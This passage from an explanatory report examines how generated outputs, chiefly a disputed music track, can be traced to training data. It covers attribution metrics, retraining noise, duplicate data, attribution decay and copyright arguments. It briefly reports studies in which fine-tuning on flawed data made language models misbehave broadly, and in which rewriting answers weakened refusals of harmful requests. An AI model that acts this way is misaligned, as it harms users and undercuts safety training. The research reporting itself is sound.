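| Removal of top-ranked items | Retrain without the highest-scoring items and compare with removing equally many random ones | The scores on average |
| Recovery of known items | Identify items that state a fact or contain a pattern, and count how many rank near the top | The scores on average, if the model learned the fact from those items |

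A method can get a poor result even when it calculates well. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) recommends separating what a method is meant to estimate from how well it does so. For example, the repaired influence formula can be accurate about a finished model that partly forgets the song but still fail a check against retraining from scratch.

### The linear datamodeling score

A common measure of attribution methods is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute it in four steps:

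1. Choose a share of the training data to remove, such as 1%, and draw many random groups of that size.
2. For each group, train a model without it and measure the output, for example the log-probability of the track.
3. Add up the attribution scores of the items in the group to get the predicted change.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results.

In symbols, with $s_i$ for the score of item $i$ and $R_j$ for the $j$th of $M$ removed groups,

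$$\text{LDS}=\rho\left(\left[\sum_{i\in R_j}s_i\right]_{j=1}^{M},\ \left[\log p_{\text{full}}(\text{track})-\log p_{\text{without }R_j}(\text{track})\right]_{j=1}^{M}\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the rank correlation. Researchers usually average the LDS over many outputs.

The model that predicts the mean of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20 shows what the LDS leaves out. Taking the model's prediction as the output and removing two numbers at a time gives, for example:

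| Removed pair | Sum of the two estimates | True change in the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | +2.0 | +3.33 |
| 6 and 8 | +0.4 | +0.67 |
| 2 and 20 | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| 8 and 20 | −2.4 | −4.0 |

For every possible pair, the estimate is 60% of the true change. The estimates are therefore in the correct order and the LDS is 1, even though they are all much too small.

An LDS is also weaker evidence about single items than it seems. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, show that if the effects of items add up, the ordinary correlation over random groups equals the correlation between the estimated and true effects of individual items. If that correlation is $r$, seeing an item's score typically reduces the uncertainty about its effect to $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times what it was before. At a correlation of 0.25, 97% of the uncertainty remains, so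 the score barely helps, while at 0.96, 28% remains.

Even then, one item's score can be badly wrong. Suppose the scores for a dataset of 50,000 songs are exactly right except for one song, which has no effect but gets a score twenty times the typical size. The correlation falls only to 0.996.

### Chance differences between training runs

Two models trained on the same data usually differ, because the software picks the starting parameters and the order of the data at random. If a developer removes the song and retrains, the track's probability will change even if the song had no effect.

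*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) splits the output of a retrained model into two parts. One is the average output over many runs on the same data, and the other is the chance deviation of the particular run. An attribution method can't predict the chance deviation from the data, so even a perfect method can't reach a perfect LDS. If $V_{\text{data}}$ is the variance that comes from removing different groups, $V_{\text{chance}}$ is the variance between runs on the same data, and the researchers average $K$ runs per group, the highest correlation to expect is

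$$\sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{data}}}{V_{\text{data}}+V_{\text{chance}}/K}}$$

If chance contributes three times as much variance as the data, a perfect method reaches an LDS of 0.5 with one run per group and 0.88 with ten. Whether an LDS of 0.4 is a good result therefore depends on how noisy the retraining was. With 300 groups, ten runs per group means training 3,000 models.

The attribution scores are also partly random, for example because of random projection, so researchers often average several independent sets. Testing more outputs doesn't remove the retraining noise in the same way, because the outputs usually share the same retrained models, and a run that deviates by chance can affect many of them at once.

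Noise is the biggest problem for single items, because removing one song from a large dataset usually changes the model very little. Suppose that removing it lowers the track's log-probability by 0.1 on average, while the log-probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1. The developer would need to train about 1,240 models with the song and 1,240 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level.

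*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) includes this variation in its measure of influence. It defines an item's influence as the difference between the distribution of outputs from many models trained with the item and the distribution from many trained without it. The two distributions can differ in average, spread or overall shape. In a small example where networks fit a curve to a set of points, removing one point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing another shifted the average only modestly but made the networks' predictions differ far more from one another. The LDS measures only effects on the average, so it would miss most of the second point's influence.

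Mlodozeniec and colleagues report that common influence methods predicted the distribution of retrained models well in their small experiments. They argue that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy", whereas earlier papers had concluded from low correlations that influence functions can't predict it in deep networks. They also prove that tracing an example's effect through the training run eventually gives the same answer as the influence formula, except in directions where the loss is flat. Unlike the formula's original derivation, the proof allows for many minima, but it requires training to settle in one of them with steps that keep shrinking. In a small network predicting concrete strength, the two calculations reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training.

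On this view, the songwriter would be claiming that generators trained without the song are, on average, less likely to produce the track. That claim is meaningful, but it describes an average over many generators, and the disputed track came from a single generator.

### Predicting how one particular model would change

Ilyas and Engstrom remove the noise by fixing the starting parameters, the data order and every other random choice, so a retrained model differs from the original only because of the missing data. MAGIC, the method that differentiates through the whole training run, then predicts the effect of removing data almost perfectly. For an image classifier trained on 50,000 small photographs, with a random 1% removed before each retraining, its LDS was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma 2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned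 on instructions, its LDS was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing.

MAGIC's predictions also had the right magnitude, whereas Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale those of TRAK and EK-FAC before plotting them together. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TRAK and EK-FAC, which are designed to predict how models behave on average rather than how one particular model would have turned out.

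These results depend on several conditions:

1. *The run must be exactly repeatable*, down to the order of the data.
2. *Training must respond smoothly to small changes in the data.* Many standard training procedures don't. Ilyas and Engstrom often solve this by treating the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but the scores then leave out whatever the model learned in those steps.
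3. *The removed share must be small.* Predictions are almost exact when 1% of the data is missing and get worse toward 20%, because the method follows a straight line.
4. *Each output needs its own calculation.* This takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one image, MAGIC was still much faster than TRAK or EK-FAC, but its cost grows with every further output.

In later tests by Chen and colleagues, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.91 on the same kind of image classifier with 1% of the data removed, and 0.78 with 5% removed. On a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from simple stories, MAGIC scored above 0.995 in both cases.

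Chen and colleagues also tried to reduce the computation by tracing combinations of outputs back through the training run instead of one output at a time. With 50 calculations for 500 outputs, their best method had an LDS of 0.34 for the images and 0.39 for the stories. With 100 calculations, it reached 0.45 and 0.55. A royalty system that must score every track would therefore lose most of MAGIC's accuracy.

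The choice of measure affected which method performed best. A second method from the same paper reproduced MAGIC's full table of scores for the images to within 16% overall, using 100 calculations, but its LDS was only 0.34. The overall error depends mostly on outputs with very large influence scores, whereas the LDS weights every output equally.

MAGIC's results are strong evidence that it ranks groups of training examples accurately. They suggest that its scores for single examples may be accurate too, but each test on the image classifier removed at least 500 images at once.

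Deng and colleagues tested single items in their study of methods that follow the training run. They left one item out of one training step, repeated the rest of the run, and measured how the loss on a test example changed. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes, from the largest step size they tried to the smallest.

| Model | Formula for AdamW, the optimizer used in training | Formula for plain gradient descent |
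|---|---|---|
| Simple network, handwritten digits | 0.21 to 0.79 | 0.08 to 0.72 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.09 to 0.79 | 0.02 to 0.53 |
| GPT-2, further training on Wikipedia text | 0.73 to 0.84 | 0.37 to 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning on instructions | 0.28 to 0.67 | 0.16 to 0.33 |

A fairly accurate method of this kind can become nearly useless with the wrong formula or a large step size. Even the better results come from an easier test than full leave-one-out retraining, because the test removes a song from only one training step when training used it several times.

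A correlation across items doesn't show how far to trust the score of a particular item. Deng and colleagues partly address this with a formula that estimates the size of each item's error without retraining. In their tests, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual error in the predicted parameters. An expert could use a similar formula to report whether the method is likely to fail on the songwriter's song.

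### Finding the sentences that carry a fact

Another way to check attribution scores is to ask a language model for a fact and see whether the training sentences that state it rank near the top. The usual baseline is BM25, a search formula that uses no information about the model. It scores texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight.

Early results were poor. In 2022, Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on facts it didn't know, and BM25 traced the answers to their sources better than TracIn did. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar also did worse than BM25 at finding passages that state the fact. In 2025, Ruis and colleagues reported using EK-FAC on models of 7 and 35 billion parameters and finding documents that supported a fact among the 500 highest-ranked in only 30 to 55% of cases.

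Researchers can be certain of an answer's correct source when the facts in it are made up. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) wrote 3,537 fictional encyclopedia articles and tried to trace nine language models' answers to the right articles. The best ordinary search method had an average recall of 35% within the top ten results, and a ranking model they trained for the task reached 52%. But finding the article that best supports an answer doesn't show whether the answer would change without that article.

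Sindlinger and colleagues point out that earlier studies of pretraining data didn't check whether the model had learned the fact from the sentences they were looking for. If it had learned the fact some other way, a low rank for those sentences could be correct. They therefore trained models with and without the relevant sentences:

1. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and filtered out the sentences that contained it.
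2. They trained one model on all the data and another on what was left.
3. They kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong.
4. They computed influence scores for those questions and counted how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property.

The models used the GPT-2 architecture and were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of text. The table gives the highest share that any of three methods (gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC) reached at the largest scale.

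| Property | Correct and incorrect example | Share of the top ten with the property | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars" / "There are all cars" | Up to 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?" / "Which ran girls?" | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negation | "I'm not playing anymore" / "I'm playing anymore" | Up to 51% | Lower |
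| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" / "The boy hurt herself" | Up to 30% | 100% |
| Facts, in a mixed collection of texts | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | Up to 35% | Lower |
| Facts, in Wikipedia | The same | Up to 26% | Lower |

BM25's perfect result for reflexive pronouns was easy to achieve, because the two example sentences differ only in "himself" and "herself" and word matching just has to find sentences with the right pronoun. But a method that uses the model's gradients and curvature found far fewer of these sentences. K-FAC was the most consistent of the three methods, TrackStar was slightly better on facts, and gradient similarity was the weakest throughout.

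These figures come from a favorable version of the test. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked each training sentence by the difference between its influence on the correct example and on the incorrect one, which cancels out what the two share. For negation and reflexive pronouns, ranking by influence on the correct example alone wasn't enough to find the property. A disputed track has no incorrect counterpart, and although an expert could make one by changing the melody, the scores would then depend on what the expert changed.

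The results for facts are the most relevant to a dispute about one source. Of 7,731 facts in a standard test, only 601 had both of their names, such as Warsaw and Poland, appear together in at least ten sentences of the mixed collection. In Wikipedia, 3,221 did. A fact counted as known only if the model got it right in three different phrasings. The full model for the mixed collection knew about 113 of its 601 facts (18.8%), and the full model for Wikipedia knew about 660 of its 3,221 (20.5%).

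The filtered models then lost only 52 of the roughly 113 facts and 261 of the roughly 660. They still answered correctly on the others, even though Sindlinger and colleagues had removed the sentences with both names and many that mentioned only one. The models may have combined other information or guessed well. In some cases, filtering even helped. For example, a model could correctly name "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic because "Warsaw", a competing answer, was largely gone from the data.

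Even the 52 and 261 facts may include some whose answers changed by chance, because Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once and with a different data order. The search was also easier than a search of the full training data, because it covered all the relevant sentences for each fact but only a sample of 5 million other sentences.

For facts in Wikipedia, only 19% of K-FAC's ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both names, while 66% mentioned only one. A few stated the same relation about something else, such as the capital of another country. These sentences are not necessarily mistakes, because a model can learn from partial cues. For example, it can learn to prefer "himself" after "the boy" partly from a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee", and many of the highest-ranked sentences without the full pattern contained such a cue. So when 30% of the top ten have a property,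 the other 70% may still have influenced the output, and testing this requires retraining without them as well.

### Removing the highest-ranked examples

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, ran this test for fifteen grammatical patterns. They trained five small language models on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and used EK-FAC to rank the sentences by how much they supported each pattern. For each pattern, they removed the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences that did not contain the pattern itself, then retrained each model with the same starting parameters and data order.

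For every pattern and all five models, this lowered accuracy on new test sentences more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency did. The additional loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing 60,000 sentences picked by BM25 also lowered accuracy less, as did removing 60,000 sentences with the pattern in the five cases where there were enough of them.

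The effect was also specific to each pattern. Removing a pattern's own supporting sentences lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points for removing another pattern's sentences. The method had found sentences that matter for a particular skill, most of which a search for shared words would have missed. The largest losses were generally for patterns the models hadn't learned well in the first place.

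This is nearly the best evidence possible that influence scores are right on average, but the test involves 2.5% of the training data. Many of the 60,000 sentences could have had no effect, or even the opposite effect, and the group would still have passed.

Results from fine-tuning experiments are more mixed. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half were bad, such as wrong medical advice. This made the models misbehave more generally. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining reduced the misbehavior substantially in every setting. They warn that scores for a single output favor examples worded like that output. They got better results by scoring how much each example contributed to a direction inside the model that represents the unwanted trait.

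Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with more ordinary data in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. For four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they used EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples by how much they encouraged or discouraged declining unanswerable questions. They then deleted the 2.5% of the data at one end of the ranking, or doubled its weight, and retrained. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and some went in the opposite direction from the prediction. Changing the weights by other amounts didn't help.

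But when Luo and colleagues kept the questions in the same examples and rewrote the answers, the models' behavior changed strongly in the intended direction, and much more than when they rewrote random examples. A second experiment, on a 7-billion-parameter model's refusals of harmful requests, showed a similar contrast. The figures are scores on one safety test, on which the unmodified model scored 0.841.

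| Examples changed | Deleted | Answers rewritten to comply with the request |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to encourage refusal | 0.825 | 0.416 |
| Predicted to discourage refusal | 0.825 | 0.584 |
| Random | 0.806 | 0.631 |

Deleting the highest-ranked examples had the same small effect as deleting the lowest-ranked ones, and deleting random examples had a slightly larger effect. The scores were therefore little help in identifying which examples the model depended on. Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores identify places in the data where new content can change the model. That is useful to a developer, but it doesn't establish dependence. If rewriting a song changes the generator, that doesn't show that the original song shaped the track.

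The datasets may explain part of the difference between these experiments. Half of each dataset in Kowal and colleagues' study was bad, so they had a lot of harmful material to remove. Luo and colleagues removed a small share of ordinary data, and their models may have learned much of the behavior before fine-tuning. Removing a single song from a generator's training data is closer to Luo and colleagues' experiment, but one song is far less than 2.5% of the data.

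### How far the methods agree

If several methods gave the songwriter's song a high score for different reasons, their agreement might make up for the weaknesses of each. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, examined how often to expect such agreement. They compared twelve methods that use four kinds of information: gradients, the model's internal states, text similarity measured by a separate model, and shared words. They fine-tuned seven language models on each of five datasets and used every method to score 1,000 documents per model.

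Methods that used different kinds of information ranked the documents very differently. The rank correlation between gradient methods and text similarity, for example, was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods used the same kind of information. It rarely exceeded 65% when they used different kinds, and the main exception was the pairing of shared words with text similarity.

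Gradient similarity and the influence function with curvature are both gradient methods, and each predicted the other's choices between pairs well, but their full rankings had almost no correlation. The prediction test may overstate agreement because it fits a new weight for every output, and the weight can be negative. Two methods that rank the documents in exactly opposite order would therefore count as agreeing perfectly.

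Attribution methods can disagree without any being wrong, because they can measure different things, such as similarity in wording or effect on the parameters. Only a retraining check can show which methods, if any, track the leave-one-out effect, and in most disputes nobody will have run one on the generator involved.

Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim, even after other methods gave negative results. A songwriter's expert could try a dozen methods and report the one that ranks the 2015 song highest, while the developer's expert could report the one that ranks it lowest. Both could describe their calculations accurately. To prevent this, the two sides would have to agree on the method, its settings and the retraining check before anyone computes a score.

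## When removing an example leaves the output unchanged

Even a perfect retraining check can be misleading about one copy of a song if the training data contains another.

### Two copies of one song

Suppose the training data contains the 2015 song and an exact copy uploaded under another name. With either one in the data, the disputed track's log-probability is 6 higher than with neither, which makes the track about 400 times as probable. Having both adds nothing. If the developer removes the original and retrains, the track is as probable as before, because the copy is still there. Removing only the copy also changes nothing, but removing both lowers the log-probability by 6.

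The leave-one-out effect of each copy is therefore zero, even though the track depends heavily on the pair. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If two fires reach a house at the same moment and either could have burned it down alone, removing just one would not have saved the house, but it would be wrong to conclude that neither fire burned it.

One solution is to measure group influence, the effect of removing all the copies together, which is 6 in this example. *GUDA*, a method for image generators, estimates group influence for sets such as all the images in one artistic style. It does this by briefly training the finished model further instead of retraining from scratch. But group influence doesn't show how to divide the credit among the group's members.

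Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide credit for a track among the songs in the training data. A song's Shapley value is how much it raises the track's log-probability when songs are added to an empty dataset one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. *Data Shapley* (2019) uses these values to divide a model's performance among its training data, and the same calculation works for the probability of one track.

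A third song supplies the drum pattern and raises the log-probability by 2 whatever else is in the data. The original adds 6 in the half of the possible orders where it comes before its copy and nothing in the other half, so its Shapley value is 3.

| | Original | Copy | Third song | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |

The three songs together raise the log-probability by 8, and only their Shapley values add up to that total. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves a general version of this result for a simplified model of learning, in which one item from a group provides the group's full value. Every item in a group of two or more then has a leave-one-out effect of zero, while the Shapley values split the group's value equally among its items.

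An equal split rewards copying. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) notes that a company could duplicate other people's data and claim half of its value. If someone uploaded nine copies of the 2015 song, the songwriter's value would fall to 0.6 and the uploader would collect 5.4. The paper proposes accounting for which items derive from which. For example, counting only the orders in which the original comes before its copies would give the original all 6. But someone has to establish which recording came first, because the model doesn't show this. Exact Shapley values also require a model for every possible combination of songs, or 8 models for three songs and more than a billion for thirty.

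Covers and live versions are not exact copies, so each one may add a little. Suppose the chorus can add at most 6 to the track's log-probability, and each recording adds half of what remains. The first recording adds 3, the second adds 1.5, and so on.

| Recordings with the chorus | Effect of removing all of them | Effect of removing one | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
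| 2 | 4.50 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 5.81 | 0.19 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 5.99 | 0.006 | 0.60 |

As the number of recordings grows, the track depends more on the chorus and less on any one recording of it.

### Switching off one source at a time

Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT found that single examples also matter less in image generators as the training data grows. They call this attribution decay and published the result in *Nature Communications* in August 2026. They had described their method in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024).

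The researchers studied diffusion models, which start from random noise and turn it into an image by repeatedly predicting and removing noise. They trained an ensemble of smaller models, usually 22, each on a different half of the data, instead of one model on all of it. At every step, the ensemble averages its members' predictions. To see what it would have generated without a certain source, they switched off every member trained on that source and ran the rest from the same starting noise. A source can be a single image, all the photographs of one person or all the works of one artist.

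The method works because each source is assigned to a different combination of members. With four members and two per source, for instance, there are six possible pairs, enough for six sources. Switching off one source's pair leaves every other source with at least one member that trained on it. With 22 members and 11 per source, there are 705,432 combinations, more than enough for the largest dataset in the study.

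The remaining members were trained without the source and don't need retraining, so chance differences between training runs don't affect the comparison. But switching off half of the ensemble can change an image for reasons unrelated to the missing source, which is more likely to exaggerate the source's effect than to hide it. The removal may also be incomplete for some of the ensembles in the 2024 preprint, including those trained on paintings. These ensembles used compressed images, and the compression software, taken from Stable Diffusion, may have been trained on the removed pictures. For some of the photographs of faces, Dai and Gifford ruled this out by training their own compression software on separate images.

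For the 2026 study, they trained 24 ensembles on datasets of 256 to more than 160,000 images from seven public collections, according to MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026). The images looked about as good as those from 24 conventional diffusion models with the same training data. For each generated image $y$, the researchers measured what they call the counterfactual radius:

$$r(y)=\max_i\lVert y-y_{-i}\rVert$$

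Here $y_{-i}$ is the image that the ensemble generates from the same noise with source $i$ switched off. The radius is the largest change that removing any one source can cause. It shrank as the training data grew, following an inverse power law, so every tenfold increase in data reduced it by about the same factor.

Dai and Gifford also trained 1,282 separate models from scratch on small sets of data and found the decay there too, so it was not just a product of switching off members. The radius still shrank when they kept the removed share of the dataset constant, so the decay was not simply due to one source being a smaller share of a larger dataset. The radius also shrank in models that follow text prompts.

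The choice of distance measure could also matter, because two images can differ in many pixels and still look alike. In the preprint, the decline was very clear when Dai and Gifford compared pixels, but it was not statistically significant at the 5% level with two of four measures designed to match human perception. MIT reports that the 2026 result was significant for both pixels and a measure of meaning.

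The results of removing all of an artist's work are closest to the songwriter's concerns. Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, a commentary from a site about the visual technology business, describes two examples from the study. One ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks generated an image whose closest match was a 15th-century painting attributed to Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing everything by Campin changed the image substantially. When the training set had 50,000 artworks, removing everything by Thomas Jones, whose work was the closest match, left the image essentially unchanged.

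The preprint describes collections of the same sizes, with works by 744 and 2,108 artists. The average artist contributed fewer than two works to the smaller collection and about 24 to the larger one. Removing an artist from the larger collection usually removes more pictures, but the effect is smaller.

Even when the dataset is small, an image may not depend on any one source. In the MIT News edition of the article, Gordon (2026) shows a portrait, from a model trained on the work of 744 artists, that barely changes when any one artist is left out. Dependence on a source varies between outputs, so the size of the training data alone can't settle a dispute about a particular track.

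### From no change to no copying

Some people take attribution decay to mean that the outputs of large generators are not copies of anyone's work. The argument has three premises:

1. Removing any one source leaves the output unchanged.
2. A source whose removal leaves the output unchanged had no effect on it.
3. An output on which no source had an effect is not derived from any of them.

Removing training data rarely leaves an output exactly unchanged. In the preprint, Dai and Gifford trained an ensemble to draw handwritten digits in pure black and white, and divided its roughly 60,000 training images into 190 random groups. For 14 of 3,731 generated digits, removing any one group left every pixel the same. With color or shades of gray, some pixels almost always change slightly, so the researchers count an image as nearly unattributable if the change is below a threshold. They write that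 the right threshold depends on the context. For music, the threshold would need particular care, because a few different notes could matter a lot to a court while changing little in the recording as a whole.

In MIT's article, Dai argues that if the output stays the same without a piece of data, that data did not affect it, and that if this is true of every piece, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one of them. The two copies of the 2015 song are a counterexample. Removing either one alone leaves the track unchanged, but the track depends on at least one of them being there.

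Dai and Gifford's method would give the same misleading answer for these two copies if they counted as separate sources. Switching off the original's 11 members would leave 11 others, and on average five or six of those would have trained on the copy. Dai and Gifford acknowledge that they don't test removing several sources at once. In one experiment, however, they treat whole categories as sources, such as all images of the same digit. Removing a category generally made its images less common in the output, by about as much as retraining without it did. A generator can therefore depend on a group of images even if it doesn't depend noticeably on any single one.

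Memorized images make the problem more obvious. Dai and Gifford, according to Kaptur, note that commercial diffusion models still produce near-copies of training images about once in a million outputs. Suppose a photograph occurs a hundred times in the training data and the generator reproduces it almost exactly. Removing any one copy would probably leave the output unchanged. By the argument above, the output would have no source, although anyone could see which photograph it reproduces.

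Copies and imitations also remain in the data when researchers remove everything by one artist. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) suggests that an image might still resemble a Picasso after all of Picasso's work is removed. If so, the model must have learned what a Picasso looks like from something else, such as reproductions filed under other names or paintings by imitators. Kaptur makes the same point about a similar *Mona Lisa* example that circulated in press coverage but isn't in the study. Removing one file doesn't remove the work from the data. Similarly, removing the 2015 recording would leave its covers, and a melody learned from a cover is still the songwriter's.

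Liu and colleagues found that language models could still complete many passages after every exact copy was deleted from the training data. Near-copies and fragments also explain most of this result. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on OLMo 2 1B with 1,000 memorized sequences, and the retrained model could still complete a significant share of them.

Kaptur reports Dai and Gifford's conjecture that attribution decays because large datasets contain the same features many times, so the remaining items make up for whichever one is missing. That explanation fits these examples. If they are right, removing duplicates from the training data, which developers do to reduce memorization, might make outputs easier to attribute.

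But a feature can recur in training data because many people used it independently or because they copied it from one source. Thousands of painters have placed a sitter in front of a dark background without copying one another. If a generated portrait shares only such features with a particular painting, Dai is right that it makes little sense to attribute the portrait to that painting. That reasoning doesn't apply when the repeated feature is a distinctive chorus that dozens of musicians took from one song. Removing one example at a time leaves the output unchanged in both cases.

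US courts require a copyright plaintiff to prove that the defendant had access to the work. In their preprint, Dai and Gifford argue that unattributable images might get around existing copyright standards, because a model can generate them without access to any given training image. But the developer still had access in the ordinary sense, since the image was in the training data. Their argument is closer to a claim of independent creation, in which the model would have generated the same output without that image.

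Earlier papers state this kind of defense more precisely. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) compares a model with a "safe" model that trained without any access to the protected work. The model is $k$-near access-free for a prompt if its outputs differ from the safe model's by at most $k$ bits, under some measure of the difference between probabilities. With the strictest such measure,

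$$p_{\text{model}}(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})\le 2^k\,p_{\text{safe}}(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})$$

If $k$ is 3, the model can be at most eight times as likely as the safe model to generate a track with the songwriter's chorus. This limit is reassuring only if the safe model is unlikely to generate the chorus. A model trained on twenty covers of the song could be very likely to generate it, so it would be a poor safe model. The paper does not specify what counts as training without access.

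*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) bases its standard on clean-room design, a practice in the technology industry. A company that wants to build a compatible version of a rival's product gives its engineers a description of what the product does but keeps the product from them. This defense against a claim of copying fails if the engineers already know the rival's design. By analogy, a generator that learned the chorus from covers does not meet this standard, even if the original recording was never in its data. To use the defense against the songwriter, a developer would have to remove the covers and other copies too, then show that a generator trained without them still produces the track.

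### Large-scale training as a defense

Dai acknowledges that the result could help companies that copied the most. On the view that training on people's data is infringement, "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is," Dai told The Art Newspaper. In the article, *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, Yavuz (2026) asks whether a generator could still make something like David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* if all of Hockney's work were missing. Dai called such scenarios speculative but said it could, if traces of the painting remained in the data.

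Dai also expects that companies that are sued could remove an image, show that the output stays the same, and use this as an argument against infringement. But Dai thinks the matter is "trickier" than a general defense for AI companies, because artists could sue together, and if all of them withdrew their work, the model would not exist. Dai in effect accepts that many works can have a large influence as a group even when each has a negligible influence alone. This argument doesn't help a songwriter who sues alone, unless the court also considers recordings derived from the song.

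Gifford goes further and regards the generators as creative. In MIT's article, Gifford argues that companies should change their models so they can show that their outputs are not derivatives of individual people's work. Kaptur describes the study's proposed method, in which a developer would generate many images, measure the counterfactual radius of each and keep only those below a threshold. This filter would catch images that depend on one source, but it could let through a near-copy of a photograph that occurs a hundred times in the data under different names. Before using it, a developer would need to find the duplicates and count them as one source.

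Yavuz notes that a company that successfully defends its model's outputs could still be liable for how it trained the model, as in the Munich court's ruling against Suno.

Kaptur goes too far in advising artists to stop building cases on resemblance. The advice is based on another result in the study, in which Dai and Gifford used exact removal to measure how often the training image that looks most like an output is the wrong one to credit. The error rate approached 100% as datasets grew. But when removing any single image has almost no effect, the image with the largest effect may have only slightly more effect than thousands of others, so failing to pick it out doesn't matter much. Likewise, if the data contains fifty copies of a painting, a close resemblance can be good evidence that the generator drew on the painting, even though it can't show which copy mattered.

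James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, says in MIT's article that attribution, if it worked, would reliably show whether a similarity comes from copying or coincidence. Because the study suggests that attribution will fail for interesting models, he expects that technologists and courts "will need to resort to other methods for assessing copying". He doesn't specify which methods, but two candidates are long verbatim outputs and developers' records. Neither requires showing that removing one file would change the output.

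### No effect, or an effect that the method missed

Dai and Gifford's evidence is narrower than the claim in Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* that their study shows proof is "impossible". They studied image generators built to allow exact removal, with at most 162,770 training images. According to Kaptur, commercial generators train on around a billion, about 6,000 times as many. The preprint extends its trend line to 100 million images and predicts changes too small to notice, but nobody has measured them at that scale. The 1,282 separately trained models provide a check only for small datasets, so it remains possible that large conventional models depend on single items more than large ensembles do.

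According to MIT's article, whether attribution decay occurs in large language models is an open question. It is also an open question for music generators that predict tokens. If Dai and Gifford are right that repetition in the data causes the decay, it should occur in both kinds of model, because popular texts and songs also exist in many versions. A rare recording by an unknown songwriter might remain easier to attribute than a hit.

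The study's result also differs from the more common complaint that attribution methods don't work well. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) write in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* that current methods aren't reliable or robust enough to use outside research. A better method could solve that problem, but it still couldn't find a large effect from one item if there isn't one.

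The 2024 preprint shows how an approximation can make attribution look easier than it is. Besides removing examples exactly by switching off ensemble members, Dai and Gifford used a linear approximation that estimates the effect of removal with less computation. They tested both methods on ensembles trained on 384 handwritten digits and checked whether any of the eight training digits with the largest effects were also among the eight that looked most like the output. With exact removal, there was an overlap for 272 of 1,024 generated digits, compared with about 159 expected by chance. Retraining gave 283, and the approximation gave 838. A person comparing the images would find the approximation's results more convincing, but the overlap came largely from the approximation itself.

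Removing the song alone and removing it together with everything derived from it would separate three situations:

| Situation | Remove only the 2015 recording | Remove the recording and everything derived from it |
|---|---|---|
| The track depends on this recording | The track becomes much less probable | The track becomes much less probable |
| The track depends on the song, but other versions can replace the recording | Little changes | The track becomes much less probable |
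| The generator could have made the track from unrelated music | Little changes | Little changes |

An unreliable method could produce a low score in any of these situations. Even an accurate leave-one-out estimate couldn't distinguish the second from the third. To do that, an expert would need to know which recordings derive from the song and which only share an older source with it, a common defense in music cases. The developer would then have to retrain the generator without the whole group, unless they had built it so that they could switch off groups of recordings.

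## Tracing AI-generated music to its source songs

Retraining a commercial music generator to divide a royalty payment would cost far more than the payment. Companies and researchers who trace generated music to its sources mostly use two cheaper methods. One is to search the training data for the songs that sound most like the generated track. The other is to make the generator "unlearn" the track and check which training songs it then predicts less accurately.

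### Searching for the most similar songs

The search relies on an encoder, a neural network that turns a stretch of audio into a list of numbers called an embedding. Clips that sound alike to the encoder get similar lists. A typical search has four steps:

1. Cut the generated track and every training song into short, overlapping clips, for example ten seconds long with a new clip starting every second.
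2. Compute an embedding for each clip.
3. Compare every clip of the track with every clip of each song.
4. Give each song the score of its best match, and list the songs with the highest scores.

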